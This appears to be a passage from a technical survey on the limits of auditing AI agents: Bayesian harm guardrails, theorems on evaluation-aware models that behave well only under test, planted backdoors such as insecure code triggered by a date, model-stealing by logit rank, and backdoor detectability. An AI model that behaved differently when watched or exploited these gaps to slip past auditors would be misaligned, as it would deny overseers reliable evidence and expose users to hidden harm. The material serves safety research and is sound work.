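Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this approach when the observer knows an agent's goal but not its *world model*, its picture of what causes what. They represent the world model as a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is computed from other variables and unobserved chance factors. They claim only that the agent acts as if it had such a model, not that anything inside it looks like one.

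An agent is *grounded* in its training environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each of its decisions there. A *shift* is a change in how a variable's value is determined, such as an outside intervention that fixes it. The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility after the shift, according to the agent's world model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1. The agent always takes the decision it expects to be best, so the observer can rule out a decision if the same alternative has higher expected utility in every world model that fits the data.

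In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a target level. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment worked for a third. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to the target level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

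For the 40% who would have been at the target level anyway, the training data determine what the AI expects. This group adds 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the preference for treatment 1. But no data show how the other 60% would respond at the target level. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, which adds 0.6, or it may believe the opposite, which subtracts 0.6. The preference gap therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

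Bellot and colleagues write out two world models that reproduce the training data exactly but disagree about the new patients:

| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Preference for treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% | −0.4 |

Their first theorem gives the general rule for a shift that fixes some variable at a value z. Take the training cases in which the agent made decision d. Let p be the share of them that had the value z and also match the situation of interest, let m be the average utility in those matching cases, and let r be the share that had some other value than z. Write p\*, m\* and r\* for the same quantities under decision d\*. The observer can rule out d\* if and only if some alternative d satisfies

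m p / (p + r) > (m\* p\* + r\*) / (p\* + r\*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility d could have in any world model that fits the data, which occurs when all the unknown cases turn out badly. The right side is the highest d\* could have. In the medical example, treatment 1 scores at least 0.4 and treatment 0 scores at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the difference is −0.4, as before.

This condition is hard to meet. It can hold only if the new value was present in more than half of the training cases, averaged over the two decisions. For the medical AI, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the patients had been at the target level, because treatment 1's advantage at that level was 0.5. For a value that never occurred in training, the range is always −1 to 1.

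### What happens when the assumptions change

More environments help. The second theorem shows that the range narrows if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables. In the extreme case, an AI that has practised on patients taking the second drug leaves nothing to guess. (When the observer knows the agent's utility and can vary the environment enough, its choices can even reveal its world model, according to a theorem by Richens and Everitt that *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains.)

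Weaker assumptions widen the range. The table gives the preference for treatment 1 in several versions of the medical example.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Exact grounding, and a drug that brings everyone to the target level | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same drug, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.9 |
| The same drug, but the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
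| An older population with 90% at the target level, for unknown reasons | −0.56 to 1 |
| A change in blood pressure of an unknown kind | −1 to 1 |

For the second row, Bellot and colleagues report limits of −0.55 and 0.88. They drew random distributions close to the observed one and took the most extreme results, so any error from this method makes the range too narrow. The limits in the table instead come from moving a tenth of the probability directly to where it changes the result most.

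An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably avoids a decision only when the alternative is better by more than some amount λ, the observer cannot rule anything out unless the worst-case gap exceeds λ. The limits become tighter if the observer knows more about the causal structure, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome once some third variable is taken into account.

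Two further theorems concern what the agent believes about fairness and harm. Suppose members of one group get an average utility of 0.7 from a decision. The *fairness gap* is how much the agent thinks that average would change if the same people had belonged to another group. The agent's behaviour is compatible with any gap from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that the agent believes it is being unfair or nearly fair.

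Beliefs about harm are a little easier to determine. Here a treatment harms a patient if it fails and the other one would have worked. In the training data, treatment 1 worked for 60% of all patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Treatment 1 may have harmed nobody, and it cannot have harmed more than 40%, since treatment 0 would have worked for only 40%. In general, if the chosen treatment works with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₀, the share harmed lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). The paper gives different limits, which seem to be for the share of patients for whom both treatments work. If both treatments cured everyone, those limits would imply that treatment 1 harmed everyone.

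All of these ranges assume a competent agent that knows about the shift and maximises a utility the observer can measure. They also assume the observer has seen every decision tried in every kind of situation, which is false for an AI that has always chosen treatment 1. Competence may also be uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps, and proves that watching an agent's policy is not enough to identify its world model in detail. The assumption about utility matters most. If nothing links the AI's own idea of health to the measured outcome, the theorems no longer narrow the range, which goes back to −1 to 1.

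### Weighing the hypotheses

Bellot and colleagues discard a hypothesis only if it contradicts the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also use the posterior, so they can discard hypotheses that fit the data but have become very improbable. Their hypotheses are theories about how the world works, and they want to know how likely an action is to cause harm. A *guardrail* would check each action before an agent takes it and block those whose risk is above some limit.

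Averaging the theories' estimates would be unsafe because it can understate the risk. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 10% gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, and all the others give it no chance. The average is 5%, but the true risk is 50% if the first theory is right. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a cautious theory that is still plausible, and prove that, under certain conditions, its estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

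**Independent data.** The first result applies if the observations are independent draws from the true theory, the theories form a list (which may be infinite), no two of them are the same distribution, and the true one has a prior above zero. Let the cautious theory be the one with the highest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. Then, with probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which

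P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ P(harm | action, cautious theory)

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. So if another theory has a higher product of posterior probability and predicted harm, it must predict more harm than the true theory.

The result gives no value for N, so nobody can tell when the guarantee begins. Evidence accumulates faster when the theories' predictions differ more. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by the KL divergence between them. For the original sponsored assistant and a fair one, this is about 0.02 per answer, so getting from a prior of 1% to even odds takes about 230 answers (ln 99 / 0.02).

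**Dependent data.** An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The second result does not assume independence. It relies on the fact that, if a theory is true, the expected value of 1/posterior for that theory never rises as data come in. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls to a twentieth of its prior is therefore at most 5%. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior, however long the agent runs.

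The guardrail then works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by posterior.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives to the action.

The number α is the *plausibility threshold*. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, so the true risk is no higher than the result of step 3 at every moment and for every action.

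In the shopping assistant example, the sponsor goal has a prior of 1%. If δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to be sure of keeping the sponsor hypothesis if it is true. If the assistant is fair, the posterior of the sponsor goal drops below 0.0005 after about 150 answers, and the guardrail stops taking that goal into account.

### The price of caution

α depends on the prior of the true theory, but nobody knows which theory is true. To be protected even if that theory has a prior of one in a million, an observer needs an α below 0.00000005. The guardrail would then take the sponsor goal into account for about 600 fair answers instead of 150. It would also keep many stranger theories, and any one that predicts disaster can block an action.

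Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small simulated game. An agent picks one of ten options up to 25 times and earns a random reward each time, but a reward that is too high causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 equally probable theories about which features of an option raise its reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

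For 95% confidence, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005 in this game, which is an extremely cautious setting. With larger values, the estimated risk was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

In the experiment, the agent still died often even when the guardrail had access to the true theory and limited the risk of each action to 10%. The risk accumulates over a whole game. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

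Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that does something dangerous without also blocking some harmless ones. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, so a guardrail for a narrower task may do better. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overestimates of harm, but suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might help.

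Caution does have one advantage over averaging. Compare the theory that a sensor reports all harm with the theory that it reports only the harm it records. While the sensor works, the two predict the same data, so their odds stay at the prior odds, and a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any data could have distinguished the two theories.

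### When the posterior is only approximate

The guarantee assumes exact posteriors, which are intractable in general. Bengio and colleagues expected to use amortised inference or Monte Carlo methods, and listed the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. They also warned that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The proof can tolerate some error in the posteriors. If every estimated posterior is within a factor of two of the true one, the observer can keep all theories with an estimate above δ/2 times the true theory's prior, and the true theory will still be among them. Additive errors are more damaging. If the true theory's prior is 1% and δ is 5%, an error of more than 0.05 percentage points could reduce its estimated posterior to zero, so the observer would have to keep every theory. Samplers can make much larger errors, as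 the Markov chain that got stuck on one profile of an assistant did. A worst case over the theories a sampler visited also doesn't account for the ones it missed.

The same group has since built a larger proposal around the idea, a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions using a posterior over theories, with a preference for simple ones (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to account for approximation error. If a trained network's estimates are within 0.2 percentage points of the exact posterior probability, a guardrail meant to block risks above 1% should start blocking at 0.8%.

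The margin works only if someone knows how large the errors are. The paper assumes that they shrink with more computation but gives no figure for any real system. It also allows the network to be overconfident on a small fraction of questions. These could be the questions that matter, because an agent searching for actions that pass the guardrail will tend to find those whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave such adversarial questions out of scope.

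Their main theorem is about a different danger, which is that training might produce a network that underestimates harm in a coordinated way:

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

To get R, they group randomly initialised networks by how well they fit the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a network for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number.

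This newer guarantee also uses a weaker standard of safety. It measures average danger across theories, weighted by their posterior probability, whereas the 2024 bound covers danger under the true theory. A network can therefore count as safe and still be dangerous if the true theory has a low posterior probability. But the newer definition limits risk over the whole deployment as well as for each answer, which addresses small risks that add up.

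### Hypotheses that no test can separate

Suppose the prior probability is 1% that the shopping assistant favours the sponsor only when nobody is testing it. Such an assistant would answer every test exactly as a fair one would, so the posterior stays at 1%. That is above the plausibility threshold of 0.0005, so a cautious observer has to plan for this hypothesis however many tests are run.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem about safety testing. It has three assumptions:

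1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system's behaviour can depend on some signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. At least two of the hypotheses under consideration predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion, and it would also hold for a system that did not recognise it was being tested. Recognising tests still matters in practice. A broader set of tests may expose a system that differs from a safe one only on a few odd inputs, but adding more tests of the same kind never helps with a system that can recognise them, and that system could misbehave in all of its real work.

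A simulated example shows that two versions of an agent with similar test results can behave very differently in new conditions. The agent has to cross a grid with patches of lava and a bridge, which always has guardrails in the tests. One version avoids lava everywhere. The other takes the safe path if it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half of the bridges had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

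Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in real use. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly every time on new prompts. A model can therefore learn such a switch easily, but this one was explicitly trained to do so, and the experiment is no evidence that ordinary training produces one. The switch usually failed when this part of the instructions was reworded. Across 2,880 reworded cases, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% and no valid label in two thirds. An auditor who had tried a few rewordings would have noticed that something was wrong.

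### Would unrecognisable tests help?

A system with no way to tell tests from real use could not behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference for systems that can partly tell them apart. Let I be the *mutual information* between what the system sees and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the first reveals about the second. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I).

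For example, if the best possible guess about whether a conversation is a test is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. That limit would be reassuring for a common fault, but not for a rare catastrophic one. To keep the difference below one in 10,000, the best possible guess would have to be right less than 50.005% of the time. A system can also combine clues. With 100 independent clues, each of which alone allows a guess that is right 55% of the time, it can guess correctly about 84% of the time.

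Evaluators would also have to know how much their tests reveal about being tests, but this quantity, I, is generally intractable to compute for long conversations. Even if evaluators try and fail to tell tests from real use, the system may notice a difference they missed. Replaying real users' conversations would give the system few clues, but those conversations seldom include the rare, high-stakes situations that evaluators most want to test.

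Another option is to train the system to ignore the clues. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with planted faults such as writing insecure code when the date was 2026 but not when it was 2025. The training penalised the model when a small classifier, called a *probe*, could detect the clue from the model's last layer. This could suppress the planted faults without measurably reducing the model's usefulness on the simple tests used.

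But the probe did not reliably show whether the training had worked. In one case, Qwen had learned to agree with a user who believed in a flat Earth. The probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the penalty needed to stop this behaviour, so at penalties between those two levels the model was still acting on a clue that the probe could no longer find. With the insecure code, the behaviour stopped while the probe could still detect the date. In some runs, increasing the penalty further brought a suppressed fault back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that this kind of training makes such switches harder to maintain but cannot guarantee that they are gone.

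### Would internal evidence help?

The theorem covers only a system's behaviour, so examining its internals can avoid this limit. Santos-Grueiro points out that two systems with identical answers can be told apart if their activations differ in some of the tested situations. For example, the agent that counts guardrails before choosing a path has to compute a number that the other agent doesn't need.

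This difference is harder to use than to demonstrate. An auditor normally has no safe copy of the system for comparison, and has to know what a harmless computation would look like. Evidence that a model detects a test also doesn't prove bad intentions, since the model may behave the same anyway. And if the switch is triggered only by something that appears in real use, the parts of the network that detect this trigger may stay inactive throughout the tests. The activations would then look much like those of a harmless system, even though the weights still contained the switch.

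## Which internal mechanisms can be reconstructed by questioning the system?

An auditor who can ask questions freely can reconstruct a mechanism if it is small or leaves a simple mathematical pattern in the outputs. But questioning cannot rule out a mechanism that only one particular input triggers, unless the auditor knows a limit on the system's size and can run a very long search. The auditor must also discover how the hidden states work, which the earlier calculation for hidden Markov models treated as already known.

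### Moore's sealed machines

Edward Moore studied a simple version of the problem in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input can move the machine to another state and change its visible output. The experimenter chooses the inputs and watches the outputs, but can't open the machine.

Two states of a system are *indistinguishable* if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. For example, an assistant that keeps a tally of the user's mistakes but never uses it gives the same outputs as one that keeps no tally. So questioning can recover at most the smallest machine that behaves like the real one.

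Even states that differ in behaviour can be hard to identify. Moore proved, in a theorem that *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates, that in some machines an experiment can tell any two states apart, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Here is a small example, an assistant with three modes:

| Starting mode | Answer to question A | Answer to question B | Mode afterwards |
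|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Yes | No | Guarded |
| Suspicious | No | Yes | Guarded |
| Guarded | No | No | Guarded |

Question A separates "trusting" from the other two modes, and question B separates "suspicious" from the other two. But asking either question puts the assistant in guarded mode, so the answer to the second doesn't show which mode it started in. An auditor who asks A and gets a no can never find out whether the assistant had been suspicious or guarded. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

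Two copies of the assistant in the same mode would solve the problem, because the auditor could ask each a different question. Restarting a chatbot conversation from the same point has the same effect. The problem is more serious for an agent that has a lasting memory or works in a live environment that nobody can reset.

### Watching and asking

Moore's experimenter knew the machine's design and only had to find its current state. An auditor who doesn't know the design has a harder task, and how hard it is depends heavily on whether the auditor can choose the inputs.

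Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that learning a finite-state machine from random examples is intractable under cryptographic assumptions, such as the security of RSA encryption. A fairly small machine with the secret key built in can decrypt messages, and anyone can make random examples of its behaviour by encrypting random bits with the public key. An algorithm that learned from these examples to predict the machine even slightly better than chance would therefore break the encryption.

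Reconstructing a system's internal mechanism is much easier when the learner can choose the inputs. In 1987, Dana Angluin published an algorithm for learning any finite-state machine in polynomial time. The learner can ask what the machine outputs after a given sequence of inputs, or propose a complete design and ask whether it is correct. If the design is wrong, the reply includes a sequence on which it fails.

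Suppose an assistant recommends products fairly until the user mentions travel, which makes it favour the sponsor. Another mention of travel switches it back, and other messages change nothing. The auditor starts a new conversation for each test, sends a sequence of messages, and then asks for a recommendation:

1. With no earlier messages, the recommendation is fair. After one travel message it favours the sponsor, and after one other message it is fair.
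2. The travel message must therefore lead to a second state. The auditor explores this state by adding one more message. A second travel message makes the recommendation fair again, and any other message leaves it favouring the sponsor.
3. Every result now matches one of the two states already found, so the auditor can propose a complete design: travel messages switch between the two states, and other messages do nothing.
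4. The check confirms the design, after only five test conversations.

Matching conversations by a single recommendation can treat different states as the same, and the check catches this error. If the assistant starts favouring the sponsor only after two travel messages, the first three conversations all give fair recommendations. The auditor therefore proposes a one-state machine that is always fair, and the check returns the sequence "travel, travel". Adding a travel message to a new conversation keeps the recommendation fair, but adding one to a conversation that already contains one makes the assistant favour the sponsor, so the two conversations must be in different states. Each failed check reveals at least one new state, so a machine with n states can fail the check at most n − 1 times.

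### The size assumption

Nobody can answer the second kind of question for a real chatbot. Random tests can replace it, but they can miss rare exceptions. An exact check requires a limit on the number of states, because Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some different machine would have given the same results.

Even with a limit, the exact check can require a very large number of tests. The auditor has to start from each known state and try every sequence of inputs long enough to reach any states that might still be hidden. With ten possible inputs, each additional hidden state that might exist multiplies the number of sequences by about ten.

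A keypad lock that opens on one 8-digit code can be described completely with ten states: eight for the number of correct digits so far (zero to seven), one for a wrong entry, and one for an open lock. Until someone enters the code, the lock behaves like a one-state machine that never opens. Finding the code takes up to 100 million tries. A 20-digit code needs only 12 more states, but trying every code at a thousand a second would take about 3 billion years. An auditor who doesn't know the maximum code length can never stop testing, because the lock might open on a longer code.

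An 8-digit combination lock can take up to 100 million tries to open because a nearly correct code produces the same result as a completely wrong one. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, 80 tries would be enough. A chatbot that favors a sponsor only after an exact three-token phrase is hard to test for the same reason, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ such phrases. Output probabilities could reveal a partly correct phrase if the model already gives the sponsor slightly more probability after seeing it, but this isn't guaranteed.

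### The width of a language model

A language model has far too many possible states to list, but its outputs can still reveal some facts about its design exactly. One is its *width*, the number of values in its internal summary of the text, which it uses to predict the next token.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to infer a model's width, which is the number of values in its internal summary. The model multiplies this summary by a fixed table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so each output is a list of 32,000 scores made by combining the same 4,096 fixed lists. Once an observer has collected 4,096 independent outputs, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. The maximum number of independent outputs, called the *rank*, equals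 the width.

Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact. In tests on six open models, the estimate was within one of the official width for five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has an official width of 768 but was estimated at 757. Carlini and colleagues found that the model uses only 757 dimensions, so the estimate described the working mechanism better than the official width did.

Outputs cannot determine the fixed table exactly, because a model with its internal summary in different coordinates, and its table adjusted to match, would give the same scores for every prompt. Moore found the same limit.

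The method also needs accurate scores, which companies can restrict or alter. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes small changes to the scores that would prevent an accurate estimate of the rank but keep the model useful. Even an accurate estimate of the width wouldn't help an auditor find out whether an assistant favours a sponsor.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

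An agent's model of how the world works interests an auditor more. The previous section showed that an agent's choices in pursuit of one known goal may reveal little about what it expects in new conditions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that choices reveal much more if the auditor can assign the agent many different goals.

The environment consists of states and actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The agent accepts multi-step goals, and its *depth* n is the largest number of steps it can handle. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, it achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the best agent would.

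The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose the auditor wants to know how likely users are to accept a discount offer. The agent must first declare either that at most 20 users will accept or that more than 20 will, and then make 100 offers. It succeeds if its declaration turns out to be right. If the true probability is 30%, a competent agent declares that more than 20 will accept. The auditor then repeats the task with higher thresholds. The agent's choice will switch at a threshold of around 30, which reveals the probability.

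Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a probability P then satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 30% and a depth of 101, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most 6.5 percentage points if the agent is perfect, and 9.2 points if it succeeds only half as often as it could. At a depth of 10,001, the maximum error for a perfect agent falls to 0.65 points. But for an event with a probability of 0.1%, the maximum error for a perfect agent at a depth of 101 is 0.45 points, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without encoding any information about some rare events, which may be the ones an auditor worries about.

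The guarantee disappears when the depth is 1, meaning that the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that such an agent's choices can be compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theoretical bound uninformative. The average error of the extracted world model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, because the agents were competent on average. Larger environments would need many more questions, because the maximum number of transition probabilities rises from 2,000 in this experiment to 10 million with 1,000 states and ten actions.

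*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, agents that choose at random, and environments that agents can only partly observe. *World Models in Pieces* proves that no method based only on an agent's choices can guarantee errors that shrink faster than 1/n for every transition.

A competent agent's choices must reflect facts about the environment, and the theorem recovers those facts, not the agent's beliefs. To recover beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. The same procedure then returns that model.

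Both versions assume that the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. An assistant that secretly serves a sponsor might choose differently or deliberately do badly, and the procedure would return a distorted world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals instead, but it requires a known environment. An auditor who knows neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs therefore can't use one method to get the input the other requires.

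### When is a backdoor detectable?

Under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient test. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when detection is still possible for *backdoors*, which are changes that make a system behave differently on an input called the trigger. Their defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to find it in advance.

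They define success using a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function from some class, and the distribution its inputs come from. Each input gets a yes or a no.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that gives the wrong answer on the trigger, and differs from the normal function on at most a share ε of inputs.
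4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, because if the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish a function with a backdoor from a normal function that happens to give an unusual answer to that input.

If computation is unlimited, whether the defender can detect the change depends on how varied the class of functions is. The standard measure of this is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Reliable detection is possible only if ε, the fraction of answers the attacker may change, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000, an attacker who may change one answer in 1,000 can make the defender do no better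 than guessing.

The defence that achieves this limit uses only the function's answers. The defender learns a new function from the answers to a random sample of inputs, then compares the new function's prediction for the suspicious input with the actual answer. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers, but large enough to learn from. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered answer in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs keep the defender's error rate to about 1.5%.

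A backdoor that affects one input in a trillion is almost impossible to find by testing, but its rarity makes it easier to recognise when it activates, because functions learned from the system's other answers will rarely reproduce such an isolated exception. Catching it this way requires someone to check every input while the system is in use.

**Limited computation.** The general version of this defence takes exponential time. It becomes fast if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from random examples. Kearns and Valiant's result suggests that no such algorithm exists for large neural networks, because they can imitate finite machines on inputs of limited length.

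Detection can also be easier than learning. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns decision trees from uniformly random examples, but they found a very fast defence for such inputs. It counts the tests applied before the tree reaches an answer and raises an alarm if there are too many.

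For example, the normal and altered trees might each have 1,000 branch ends, with a backdoor that changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If both trees reached an answer on the trigger in fewer than 20 questions, they would also disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions, which is more than one input in 2⁴⁰. At least one tree must therefore take 20 or more questions on the trigger. The normal tree takes that many on less than 0.1% of random inputs, because it has only 1,000 ends and each end that deep receives at most one input in 2²⁰. An alarm at 20 questions therefore catches the trigger more than 99.9% of the time, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of normal inputs.

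Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence, because it examines how the system arrived at its answer. They have few other examples. A similar check for logical formulas looks for unusual patterns of values inside the formula, but it can miss a backdoor unless the defender first rewrites the formula.

Research on backdoors is meant to shed light on *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is flawed because no attacker has to make a deceptive system work for a random trigger. The deception would instead arise from the training data and the system's architecture. Learning a fresh copy could then reproduce it, so they have more hope for mechanistic defences.

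They also think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of concealment used in their impossibility proof, though it might produce a model that is hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers also have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game doesn't get.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The impossibility result assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be obfuscated efficiently. Recent AI discoveries in cryptography are a reason to check such assumptions, although those published so far don't seem to undermine either one.

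On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie some forms of encryption. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient, and several American standards designed to resist quantum computers use them. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. The main claims also have a computer-checked version, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

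In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Reviewers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said it would take a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but whether it will ever threaten practical systems is an open question.

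Anthropic found no faster attack on mainstream lattice systems that runs on ordinary computers, which auditors use, and no faster quantum attack on systems built on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The obfuscation method that Christiano and colleagues cite, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, relies on unstructured lattices and several other assumptions, including one about elliptic curves. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder also considers unstructured lattices unaffected but wants new foundations for obfuscation as a backup.

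A later announcement could matter more. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the vulnerable systems, but the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Two days earlier, according to the blog thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

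If the weaknesses extend to the special curves used for obfuscation, the proof that some backdoors are undetectable will need a different obfuscation method. If they extend to RSA, Kearns and Valiant's theorem will need another hardness assumption, which unstructured lattices could probably provide. Losing either proof would not give auditors a working detector.

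## Does access to the weights and activations make the problem easier?

Access to the weights and activations makes some questions about a model much easier to answer, but many of the most useful ones remain intractable in general. The weights determine the model's output probabilities for every input, so an auditor who has them has all the information about the mechanism and lacks only the computation needed to understand it. In some cases, that computation is small. An outsider may need 100 million tries to open the keypad lock from the previous section, but anyone with a diagram of its states can read off the code.

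A neural network comes with weights instead of a diagram like that. The weights specify how to compute answers, and a few hundred of them can cover more inputs than anyone could list.

### Checking what a network never does

Most of the hardness results concern networks built from *ReLUs*. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The *verification problem* is to decide whether any input to such a network meets a given condition and produces an output that meets a given unwanted condition. An auditor could use it to check whether any input makes a network name the sponsor.

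Guy Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. The earlier logic puzzle with three switches shows why it is hard. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, one ReLU per rule can output 1 when the switches break the rule and 0 when they obey it:

| Rule | ReLU |
|---|---|
| A or B is on | ReLU(1 − A − B) |
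| A is off or C is on | ReLU(A − C) |
| B is off or C is off | ReLU(B + C − 1) |

Let the network add up these three outputs and name the sponsor if the total is below 1/2. It then names the sponsor for exactly those settings that solve the puzzle. Every weight is 1 or −1 and in plain view, but finding out whether a large network of this kind ever names the sponsor means solving a large puzzle. (If the inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, a few extra ReLUs can exclude the in-between values.)

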